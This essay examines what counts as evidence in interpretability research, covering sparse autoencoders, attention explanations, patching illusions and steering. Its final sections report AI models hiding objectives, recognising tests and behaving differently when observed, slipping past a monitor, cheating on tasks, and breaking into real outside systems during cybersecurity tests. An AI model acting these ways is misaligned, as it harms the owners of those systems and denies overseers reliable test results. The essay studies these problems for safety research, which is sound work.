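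The overlap depends on the method. Older SAE designs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK designs, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found the same pattern, with matches for 91.8% of entries in dictionaries of 512, 87.0% in dictionaries of 4,096 and 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768. (The largest also had twice as many entries active at once, so size may not explain the whole drop.)

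If two runs find different features, neither dictionary can be a complete list. But it doesn't follow that the unmatched features are false. A model might have far more features than fit in one dictionary, and each run might find a different selection. Or the runs might describe the same part of the activation space in different ways. For example, one SAE could describe a four-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and another with

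(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Every direction in the first set has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the second. If a match requires a cosine of 0.7, the two sets would count as sharing no features, even though either set can reconstruct every point in the region.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs that this happens. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature in one SAE, counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar one. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Most appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller, unstable group appeared in almost none. The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the space. The researchers then removed features to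 test their effect, taking out four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the unstable features still hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did clear damage. The unstable features also more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

This is the best evidence for SAEs here, because it helps researchers tell which entries deserve more trust. If the deception team's entry reappeared in 95 out of 95 runs, nobody could dismiss it as an accident of the random start. The entry could still reflect something all the runs share, such as the training text or the SAE's bias toward sparse descriptions. A direction can also recur without having the same effect each time. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested, in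 vision models, whether the effect of removing a feature carried over to its match in another run. Of 512 matched pairs in each of three settings, 54, 230 and 356 passed. When the researchers scrambled the matches as a null control, none of 4,608 pairs passed. The real matches therefore did far better than chance, but most of them failed in two of the three settings.

The entries an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE it split into three entries, one that responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded text. Anthropic's larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had entries for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and concluded that SAE entries are not canonical units, meaning that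 no one dictionary gives the correct set of parts. They also used a second SAE to break the entries of a first into more specific ones.

Some entries do reappear in dictionaries of other sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 72.6% of the entries in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary tested. But if a team finds one entry for deception in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, perhaps for lies, evasions and flattery, it can't tell from the SAE alone whether the model uses one concept or three. The team would have to intervene on the model to find out, for instance by checking whether the three can change independently.

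### A guarantee instead of a score

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, that an SAE preserves a model's predictions. They patch the SAE's reconstruction into one layer and measure how badly the model then predicts the next token. The patched model may use only SAE entries that were active in a separate calibration set. The average loss of the original model is then at most

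loss of the patched model + average gap between the two models' losses + Δ × share of inputs that need an entry missing from the calibration set

plus a margin for the limited size of the test sample. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The guarantee holds with a probability that the researchers choose in advance, such as 95%. It requires test texts drawn independently from the same source, and a model, an SAE and a set of allowed entries that all stay fixed before the test. To keep the loss within limits, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also mix the model's predictions half and half with uniform guessing.

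The researchers count the certificate as informative if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which for Llama 3 8B is 16.97 bits. At layer 16, the three terms are 10.72, 5.45 and 0.88 bits, which add up to 17.05, so the SAE fails however many texts the researchers test. The SAEs at layers 4, 8 and 12 fail too. At layer 30 the sum is only 7.17 bits, and a sample of 10,000 short texts was enough for a certificate. Results for GPT-2 differed little between layers, so the pattern may be specific to Llama 3 8B and its SAEs.

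The method improves on an unexplained reconstruction score because an SAE can fail the test and the test's conditions are explicit. But the pass mark is very low. Given 450,000 texts, the SAE at layer 20 also gets a certificate, although the patched model's top choice for the next token matches the original's only 36% of the time. For most purposes, the gap between the two losses is more informative than whether the SAE passed. The guarantee also covers only text like the test sample, which came from ordinary web pages, so it would not cover conversations in which a model has a reason to deceive.

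Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that they certify predictions, not the meaning or causal role of individual features. They found that assigning the activation strengths to the wrong dictionary entries made reconstruction much worse, so the learned pairing matters. But they point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to such mismatches. Even a perfect certificate would therefore show only that the reconstruction kept the information the model needs, which many different dictionaries could do.

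### From a score to the model's own feature

A team that claims "this SAE scores well" can meet its burden with the score, a random baseline and repeated runs. Readers need the baseline to tell how much of the score comes from training, and the repeated runs to tell a small improvement from noise. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who offers such scores as evidence of meaningful features train all three frozen versions alongside a new SAE and report the gap on each test separately. This is reasonable because the team already has the data and the code, and each SAE took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

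To claim that a feature is useful, a researcher needs only the evidence that pragmatists ask for, whether or not a second run would find the feature again. The random baselines don't refute such a claim. If a partly frozen SAE did the job equally well, the original would still be just as useful, but nobody could credit the original's success to its exact directions. Paulo and Belrose take this view when they call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

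The usual scores, even taken together, don't meet the burden of proof for the claim that a dictionary entry is the model's own feature. A team making that claim would also have to show that the entry reappears across runs and dictionary sizes, that the same method doesn't produce it from a model with random weights, and that changing it affects the model as the claim predicts, while changing comparable random directions does not. If the deception team finds a readable entry labelled "statements meant to mislead", it has a reason to run those experiments. Until it has run them, it can say that its SAE found a direction that is active on misleading statements, but not that the model uses that direction to represent deception.

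## What a critic has to show

A critic can easily ask for experiments like these, and there is always another one to ask for. Asking is enough on the view that whoever makes a claim must prove it, but on the view that a young field may work from unproven assumptions, the critic must show that an assumption misleads people. Each view fits some criticisms better than others, because some critics say that a team hasn't shown its claim to be true, while others say that the claim is false.

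### Four things a critique can establish

The table ranks what a critic might establish, from weakest to strongest, with the deception probe as the example.

| What the critic shows | Example | What the critic may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption could fail | Models might not store deception as a direction | The team should say whether its claim needs the assumption and, if so, support it |
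| The assumption fails in some model | In another model, a probe trained the same way detects role-play | The method does not guarantee the result, so the team must check its own case |
| The assumption fails in the case at issue | This team's probe also flags harmless role-play | This evidence does not support the claim |
| Another explanation fits better | "Role-play" predicts the probe's scores on new transcripts better than "deception" does | The claim is probably false |

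Objections lower in the table take more work to establish. Anyone can name an assumption that might fail. Showing that it fails somewhere takes an experiment, and showing that it fails in the team's own case usually takes the team's model and data. To show that another explanation fits better, the critic needs a specific rival and a test for which the two explanations predict different results. This last result is a reason to think the claim is false, while the others are undercutting objections, which only remove support for it.

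A failure in another model can still matter. Because some partly random SAEs scored well, every team with good scores has to check its own SAE. If a team claims that something holds in all models, one counterexample refutes the claim. Critics go wrong when they have evidence for one row of the table but draw the conclusion from a lower row.

### Attention as explanation

An early dispute over attention in neural networks shows how this happens. Many language networks of the 2010s gave each word in a text a weight and based their answer on a weighted average of the words' internal states. Because the weights add up to 1, it was natural to treat a large weight as a sign that the word had mattered to the answer, and researchers published heat maps of the weights as explanations.

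Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice. They compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed, and found that the two often disagreed. They then changed the weights in trained networks, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost the same. They reasoned that if very different weights lead to the same answer, the original weights can hardly explain it. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), both methods produced many such alternatives.

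"Attention is not Explanation" concluded that standard attention weights "do not provide meaningful explanations" and that people should stop treating them as explanations. The evidence supports that advice well as a default, but the claim that attention maps fail as explanations needs more evidence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation and that a fair test has to consider the whole network. A two-word text shows why. If the words have internal states h₁ and h₂ and weights a₁ and a₂, the network uses

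a₁h₁ + a₂h₂

If two words' states, h₁ and h₂, are the same, every choice of weights gives the same result. In practice the states can be nearly the same, because in a network that reads a text in order, each word's state also contains information about the words around it. The alternative weights then show that the network could have taken the information from either word, but not that its actual weights incorrectly indicate where it took the information from.

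Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed their own tests. One was to give every word the same weight, because if a network does just as well that way, its task reveals little about attention. In another, they trained a simpler network on the same task with fixed weights. Weights taken from a normally trained network helped more than equal weights did, and weights chosen to differ from the learned ones without changing the answers were less reliable. The learned weights therefore contained some information about which words mattered. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) concluded from this that nobody had proved attention unsuitable for explanation.

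Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks to give nearly the same answers with very different attention weights, but only on classification tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that it did not produce different weights.

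Jain and Wallace showed that a heat map was not enough evidence by itself. To show that the maps were wrong, they would have needed evidence that the networks relied on words with low weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter rebutted the claim that attention is not explanation without proving that it is, as they acknowledge in their title, "Attention is not not Explanation." Anyone who presented a heat map as an explanation after 2019 still had to show that it was one.

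### A direction that works without being used

Interventions usually count as stronger evidence, but they can still mislead. Suppose researchers copy the part of an activation that lies along one direction from one input to another, and the output changes as if a concept had changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model may still not use that direction for the concept.

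The explanation involves two directions. One is disconnected, meaning that its value differs between the two inputs but no later part of the model uses it. The other is dormant, meaning that later parts would respond to a change in its value, but the value is the same for all ordinary inputs. Copying along either direction alone therefore has no effect. But copying along a direction halfway between the two transfers part of the difference in the disconnected direction to the dormant one, and later parts respond to that change.

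Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this happens. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third number carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected and the second is dormant. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Now copy from the second case into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the copy adds (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0):

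(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. But the third number, which alone normally determines the output, is still 1.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, while the MLP block in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues searched that block anyway with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying along it changes the output as intended. The block compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected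 from its output. They also used DAS on the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the share of the model's preference for the right name that each copy removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they copied | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
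| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and copying the whole activation slightly raised the model's confidence in the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. No part of the residual stream is fully disconnected, so there the researchers removed the part that three important attention heads do not read. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the search can evidently succeed without anything the MLP has learned.

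Makelov and colleagues showed that patching did mislead in a particular layer, gave another explanation, and ran tests that could distinguish the two explanations. This is a much stronger criticism than saying that patching might mislead. They also limited their conclusion, accepting DAS's result for the residual stream.

### What the reply disputed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had helped develop. They argued that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it rejects even genuine directions. In the tiny network, the genuine direction is (0, 0, 1), which splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they copied from 5 into 1 using only the connected part, the output rose to just 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

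The calculation depends on leaving the connected part shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues noted that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales that part to length 1, and thought this would make the genuine direction look even worse. In this network, it makes the genuine direction look better. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, so the copy adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), the activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, which passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because it has the same connected part after rescaling. With rescaling, then, the test can't tell good directions from bad ones in a network with a single output number. The MLP in GPT-2 writes 768 numbers, so the connected parts can differ there, and the results for random weights and for the whole activation don't depend on splitting the direction.

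Wu and colleagues also doubted that there was any finding to explain. Copying along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. They objected that the percentages in the table can be large even when behaviour doesn't change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of its preference but still gives the same answer. The measure does have this weakness, but the example is a poor description of this experiment, in which GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Losing 46.7% of that preference would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a shift of this size from one of them matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

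Another of their objections was more successful. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so training may only have fitted it to produce one particular answer. But this objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test used new names, objects and sentence templates.

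The two sides hardly disagreed about the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed the answer in 4% of cases with the MLP direction and 70% with the residual-stream direction. They agreed that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but objected to calling them illusions because they saw them as facts about the network's geometry. The dispute was therefore partly about words and partly about whether the MLP plays no part in the task or contains two signals about the names that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admitted that they couldn't strictly rule out the second possibility, but thought near-perfect cancellation unlikely to be common. On either account, a team that had seen only the 46.7% would have been wrong to say that this MLP normally determines which name the model outputs.

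In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalize one of these checks. They propose comparing the effect of every learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation, which involves no training and so shows what the network itself produces. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. On one benchmark, the typical DAS score was two to three times the score for the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the training goal, from making the effect as large as possible to matching the effect of changing the entire input. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has some excess, scoring 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation. A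 larger learned effect should therefore not count as better evidence, although the excess doesn't make this direction misleading.

### AxBench and the missing comparison

Five of the seven researchers who defended DAS later helped build *AxBench* (2025), this time as critics of sparse autoencoders. The benchmark tests how well different methods can steer a model towards a concept. To steer with an SAE, researchers fix one dictionary entry at a chosen strength while the model writes. Another AI model, GPT-4o, then scores the text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean

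3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three gives zero. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model to include the concept worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, answered that this result did not do SAEs justice. They used SAEs for the same Gemma 2 family of models but changed several things at once:

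| | *AxBench* | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the entries | Existing labels from the website Neuronpedia | Tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites |
| Choice of entries | No such selection | Up to 50 of the best matches between an entry and a tag, after filtering |
| Steering strength | One value for all entries | The best of 20 values for each entry |
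| Entries active at once | More | About 10 |

With these changes, SAEs came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen then tested which changes had mattered. Using sparser SAEs made little difference, and filtering entries by their influence on the model's output helped only modestly. The selected entries steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so the choice of entries explained part of the improvement.

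But the concepts had changed as well. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that tags such as "baseball" may be easier for the model to understand. Yet they took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which had tested LoRA on the old concepts. If easier concepts helped prompting, they might have helped LoRA too. Jørgensen and Hansen have evidence that easier labels don't explain everything, since SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. Still, we can't tell whether SAEs would match LoRA on equal terms until someone trains LoRA on the Stack Exchange concepts.

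The two results are compatible. *AxBench* showed that SAEs lost with the labels and settings it used, which is a good reason not to rely on them in that form, but it did not show that SAEs can't steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen give good evidence that some SAE entries can. Their method starts with entries that closely match a tag, so it is less useful to someone who needs to steer towards a concept chosen in advance, such as honesty, and can't find a matching entry.

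### Controls with scrambled labels

In the disputes over attention, patching and steering, critics found the missing control after the claimants had published. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether a language model that explains its answer draws on what caused the answer or makes up a plausible story afterwards. Eftekharizadeh built the controls into the study and decided in advance what each result would mean.

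Eftekharizadeh created a known cause for models' answers by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, two of these models mentioned the cue in less than 2% of cases and the third in 6.4%. A model might use the cue without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh also examined model internals.

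One method copied activations from the point where the model answered to the point where it explained its answer. This shifted the model's predictions for the explanation by 0.194, where 1 is the shift from actually changing the cue. Activations from a prompt whose cue named a different option shifted the predictions by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations, whichever option the cue had named. The 0.194 shift is therefore little evidence that information about the cue carried over.

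Eftekharizadeh's most revealing result came from Llama-3.2-3B, where fitted directions recovered which option the cue named with an R² of 0.95. Removing them from the activations shifted the explanation's predictions 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. This effect was tiny, but it was statistically clear and larger than that of random directions with the same general geometry as the activations, and many studies would have tested no further.

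Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which option each cue named and fitted new directions with the same procedure. These directions contained no information about the cue, yet they reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The claim failed because the rule fixed in advance required this share to be reliably below 50%. The scrambled directions changed the activations by similar amounts, so larger edits don't explain their effect. The control isn't perfect, because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, but it showed a problem that random directions had not.

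A positive claim, here that the explanation uses the cue, must pass its control before anyone makes it, and passing is not enough if the comparison has another flaw. A claim that fails its control is "not established" rather than refuted, because the model might use the cue through another direction, in a nonlinear form, or in a part of the network that nobody tested.

One result did pass, in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation's value along the cue direction with the value it would have had under a different cue. The effect was only about 0.05% of the effect of changing the cue, but it met every condition set in advance. A separate check then showed that the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones. A larger edit could easily have a larger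 effect whatever the direction represents. The design also kept the answer fixed, so changing the cue changed whether it agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass together with both problems and did not change the rule afterwards. A fairer test would make the edits equal in size, but it has not yet been done.

### "You have not shown it" and "it is false"

A critic who says a claim has not been shown only needs to point to a relevant gap in the evidence, but one who says it is false has made a new claim and must prove it. Eftekharizadeh's rule treats finding something differently from failing to find it, and it applies equally to claimants and critics. So a critic can't use a failed control to prove that a model's explanations ignore the cue, and neither can a developer who would like that to be true.

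A critic can still support a negative claim by setting a threshold below which an effect counts as none, then showing that the real effect is below it. After Eftekharizadeh corrected a misalignment in the copying experiment, the results were consistent with a cue-specific effect at most about 2% as large as the effect of changing the cue. If 2% is too small to matter, a critic may say that the cue has no important effect by that route in that model. The experiment doesn't support a broader claim, because it used only 40 questions and one small model.

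Usually the claimant should run the missing control. For the team with the deception direction, refitting the direction with scrambled labels would take little extra work. The critic should name the control, give a reason to think it might matter, and say beforehand which result would answer the objection. Without that last step, a team could pass one control after another and never satisfy the critic. If the team won't run an easy, relevant control, readers should treat its claim as unproven.

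The critic has to run an experiment when the critic's own conclusion depends on it. Suppose the team fits directions to scrambled labels, removes them with edits of the same size, and finds that this changes 70% as many answers as removing the original direction did. The team can still say that removing its direction changes answers, but not that the change comes from removing information about deception. To then claim that the direction represents role-play, the critic must find cases where role-play or deception occurs without the other and show that the direction tracks role-play.

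## What evidence a safety claim based on internals needs

When a critic shows that a method is less reliable than its users thought, a research team may only have to soften its wording, but a developer that used it to argue that a model is safe may have to give up the argument.

### One detector, two results

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of having a hidden objective, a goal it pursues without revealing it. The developer has a detector that reads the model's activations. It flags 60% of models with a hidden objective and 10% of models without one. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have a hidden objective, and the detector flags 30 of them, along with 95 of the other 950. So 30 of the 125 flagged models (24%) have a hidden objective, as do 20 of the 875 models that pass (2.3%).

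A critic then shows that models often store objectives in ways a linear detector misses, and that this detector catches only 20% of them.

| Hidden objectives caught | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

After the critique, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden objective only from 5% to 4.5%, so the developer learns little from the test. A clean result used to cut the odds by more than half and now cuts them by a ninth. An alarm is also weaker evidence than before, since it used to multiply the odds by 6 (60% divided by 10%) and now multiplies them by 2. It still almost doubles the chance of a hidden objective, which is a good reason to look further.

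Other critiques have the opposite effect. Suppose the critic shows that the detector reacts to harmless role-play, giving it a 40% false alarm rate, but still catches 60% of hidden objectives. An alarm then means a 7.3% chance of a hidden objective instead of 24%, while a clean result still lowers the chance to 3.4%. How much a critique matters therefore depends on whether it means the detector misses more hidden objectives or raises more false alarms. Doubts about linearity mostly concern what a detector misses, so they weaken safety claims most.

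### How Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of tests

Developers have so far used internal evidence less directly than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Many of the safety tests were automated audits, in which another AI model puts the tested model into invented situations to see whether it misbehaves. If the tested model recognises that a situation is invented, it may behave better than it would in real use, and its written reasoning may not show that recognition. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of it in the model's activations.

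The main tool was an activation verbalizer, a copy of an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained to turn a single activation into a written description. Researchers applied it to the colon after "Assistant" at the start of each turn, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. They had the descriptions graded for signs of awareness. In one audit, a simulated customer of a credit union hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model offered crisis-line numbers, and in its written reasoning it treated the customer as a person who might be in distress. The verbalizer's output described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric".

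Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can make up details, but regards a concept that keeps appearing in the verbalizer's output, especially across several tokens, as solid evidence that the activations represent it. Repetition helps rule out random inventions, but not a consistent bias, such as a tendency to describe any dramatic conversation as a test.

A null control partly addresses this. Anthropic ran the verbalizer on 465 transcripts of real internal coding work and found signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, so the tool evidently doesn't describe everything as a test. But coding sessions rarely resemble audit scenarios such as a suicidal customer or a request to buy enriched uranium. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate could be higher in real high-stakes situations. Real conversations of that kind would make a better control.

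The researchers also built a probe for awareness of being tested, using prompts that did or did not describe the situation as a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Both tools flagged the four examples in the card, which makes those examples more convincing but doesn't show which tool to believe when the two disagree.

### What the 29 percent counts

According to the card's summary, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in "about 29% of transcripts" from the main set of audits. In the detailed results, signs of test awareness, mostly unspoken, appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversation branches, which are the separate conversations within an audit as the model sees them. It also appeared in a majority of complete audits, perhaps partly because some end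 with a conversation that discusses the test openly.

The reported 29% is therefore correct if "transcript" means a conversation branch. A small rate per turn adds up quickly, so if each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 27% of four-turn conversations would show it at least once. Readers who saw only one of the three figures could conclude that awareness was rare or that it was normal, depending on which one they saw.

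Anthropic concludes that the rate of test awareness is low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in extreme situations. This safety claim depends on the 71% of conversations in which the verbalizer found no test awareness. If the tool catches only 60% of the conversations in which the model is aware of the test, and never raises a false alarm, the true share is about 48% rather than 29%. Anthropic also doesn't state what rate would have been too high.

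### What happened when researchers suppressed it

Even a perfect count of how often a model is aware of being tested wouldn't show whether that awareness affects its behaviour. To find out, Anthropic subtracted vectors from the activations of an earlier version of Mythos Preview during the audits. The researchers made three vectors, each from a set of paired, similar prompts. The sets covered recognising a test, having one's outputs monitored, and acting differently when observed. As a null control, they made other vectors from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". They subtracted the vectors at about the highest strength that did not garble the model's output.

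With awareness suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users who wanted to misuse it. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The altered model still misbehaved less than unaltered versions of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

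These results are mildly reassuring about deception, but it isn't certain that the suppression worked. The evidence that it did is that the model mentioned tests less often, but most of the awareness the verbalizer had found was unspoken. The model could have stopped mentioning tests while still representing them. Counting instances of unspoken awareness in the altered model would provide better evidence.

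The increase in misuse has the same two possible explanations as the earlier result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model may have refused some harmful requests only because it suspected a test, or the vectors may have contained some of its general wariness of suspicious requests, which would also protect it in real use. The train vectors are unrelated to wariness, so they can't distinguish these explanations. A vector for distrusting a user, made from prompts that don't involve tests, would be a more useful control.

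### How much the risk assessment depended on internals

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the card, examined whether Mythos Preview might act on its own in ways that contribute to serious harm later, for example by sabotaging safety research. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The model's awareness of tests weakens the support for that conclusion without showing that it is false. Anthropic's main reply is that it also monitored the model during real work inside the company. Suppression is a secondary reply, for extreme situations that seldom come up in such work. Anthropic says that suppression provides "some evidence" against misbehaviour that appears only when the model thinks a situation is real, but admits to having no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal such misbehaviour. The researchers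 also did not use suppression in their most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers.

Most of the remaining argument is about behaviour and ability. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to be hiding dangerous tendencies because it is poor at keeping secrets. In one test, which required it to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one, it escaped a monitor's notice only about 4 to 5% of the time. Anthropic also considers it less likely that the model has dangerous tendencies that never came up during testing, because real work in the company probably includes opportunities for every kind of harm it examined. For each kind of harm, Anthropic lists the factors that reduce the risk, such as monitoring and computer security, and rates them weak or moderate. It does not list evidence from activations as a separate factor for any of these harms.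 Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise relied on tests of what the model could do.

A critic who discredited the work on activations would therefore weaken Anthropic's argument about extreme situations but leave most of the rest intact. That is a sensible way to use uncertain evidence, but Anthropic goes too far in calling data from real internal use "inherently immune" to evaluation awareness. Real work can't be a test that the model recognises, but a model might still behave well there because it expects to be watched. Anthropic admits that such data may be too uniform to reveal misbehaviour that appears only in strange situations. In one exercise, its audit missed a model that researchers had deliberately trained to put flaws into code.

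### What changed with later models

Anthropic's later risk ratings changed for reasons that had little to do with activations. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card first listed the risk from misalignment as "low", which Anthropic (2026) then corrected to "very low" to match the main text. In September, Anthropic rated the risk from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "low rather than very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

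In those incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Believing they were in a test seems to have made them more reckless, though discussions of evaluation awareness usually assume that this belief makes a model behave better. A developer therefore can't assume that awareness only makes test results look too good.

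Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The alignment assessment is only one of four reasons the report gives for thinking that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The others are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the details of how Anthropic trained the models in question.

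Anthropic used a new measure for Mythos 5.2, released in November. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted any sign of unspoken awareness, even if it wasn't connected to a choice.

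cheema objects that the card says little about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in which direction or by how much. This is a strong objection, because a developer needs that information to decide how far to discount its audits. A judge who sees a connection in the internal evidence has also not shown that awareness caused the choice. An intervention could test that, though it would need better controls than the train vectors.

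*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures the effect more simply. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added one line to the prompt to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, fell from 34% to 7%, while that of Fable 5.1 barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But it shows an effect on behaviour without assuming anything about how models store concepts.

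The strongest evidence about Mythos Preview came from work inside Anthropic, and such evidence covers less of a model's use when the model has many more kinds of users. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to everyone (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low, but complained that such ratings are "a function of vibes", since Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz thinks that most of these decisions are good, but a critic still can't tell which result would have changed the rating.

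### Why finding nothing proves so little

Flaws in interpretability tools matter most when a search for deception finds nothing. Researchers can test a suspicious finding with interventions, but when they find nothing, they can only test how well the tools detect deception.

Researchers also don't know how much of a model they would have to understand before they could rule out deception. Even if they had explained 99% of what it computes, the deception could be in the other 1%. Models seem to combine some tidy mechanisms with many messy special cases. A complicated skill such as deceiving people may well depend on the tidy mechanisms, but that is only a guess.

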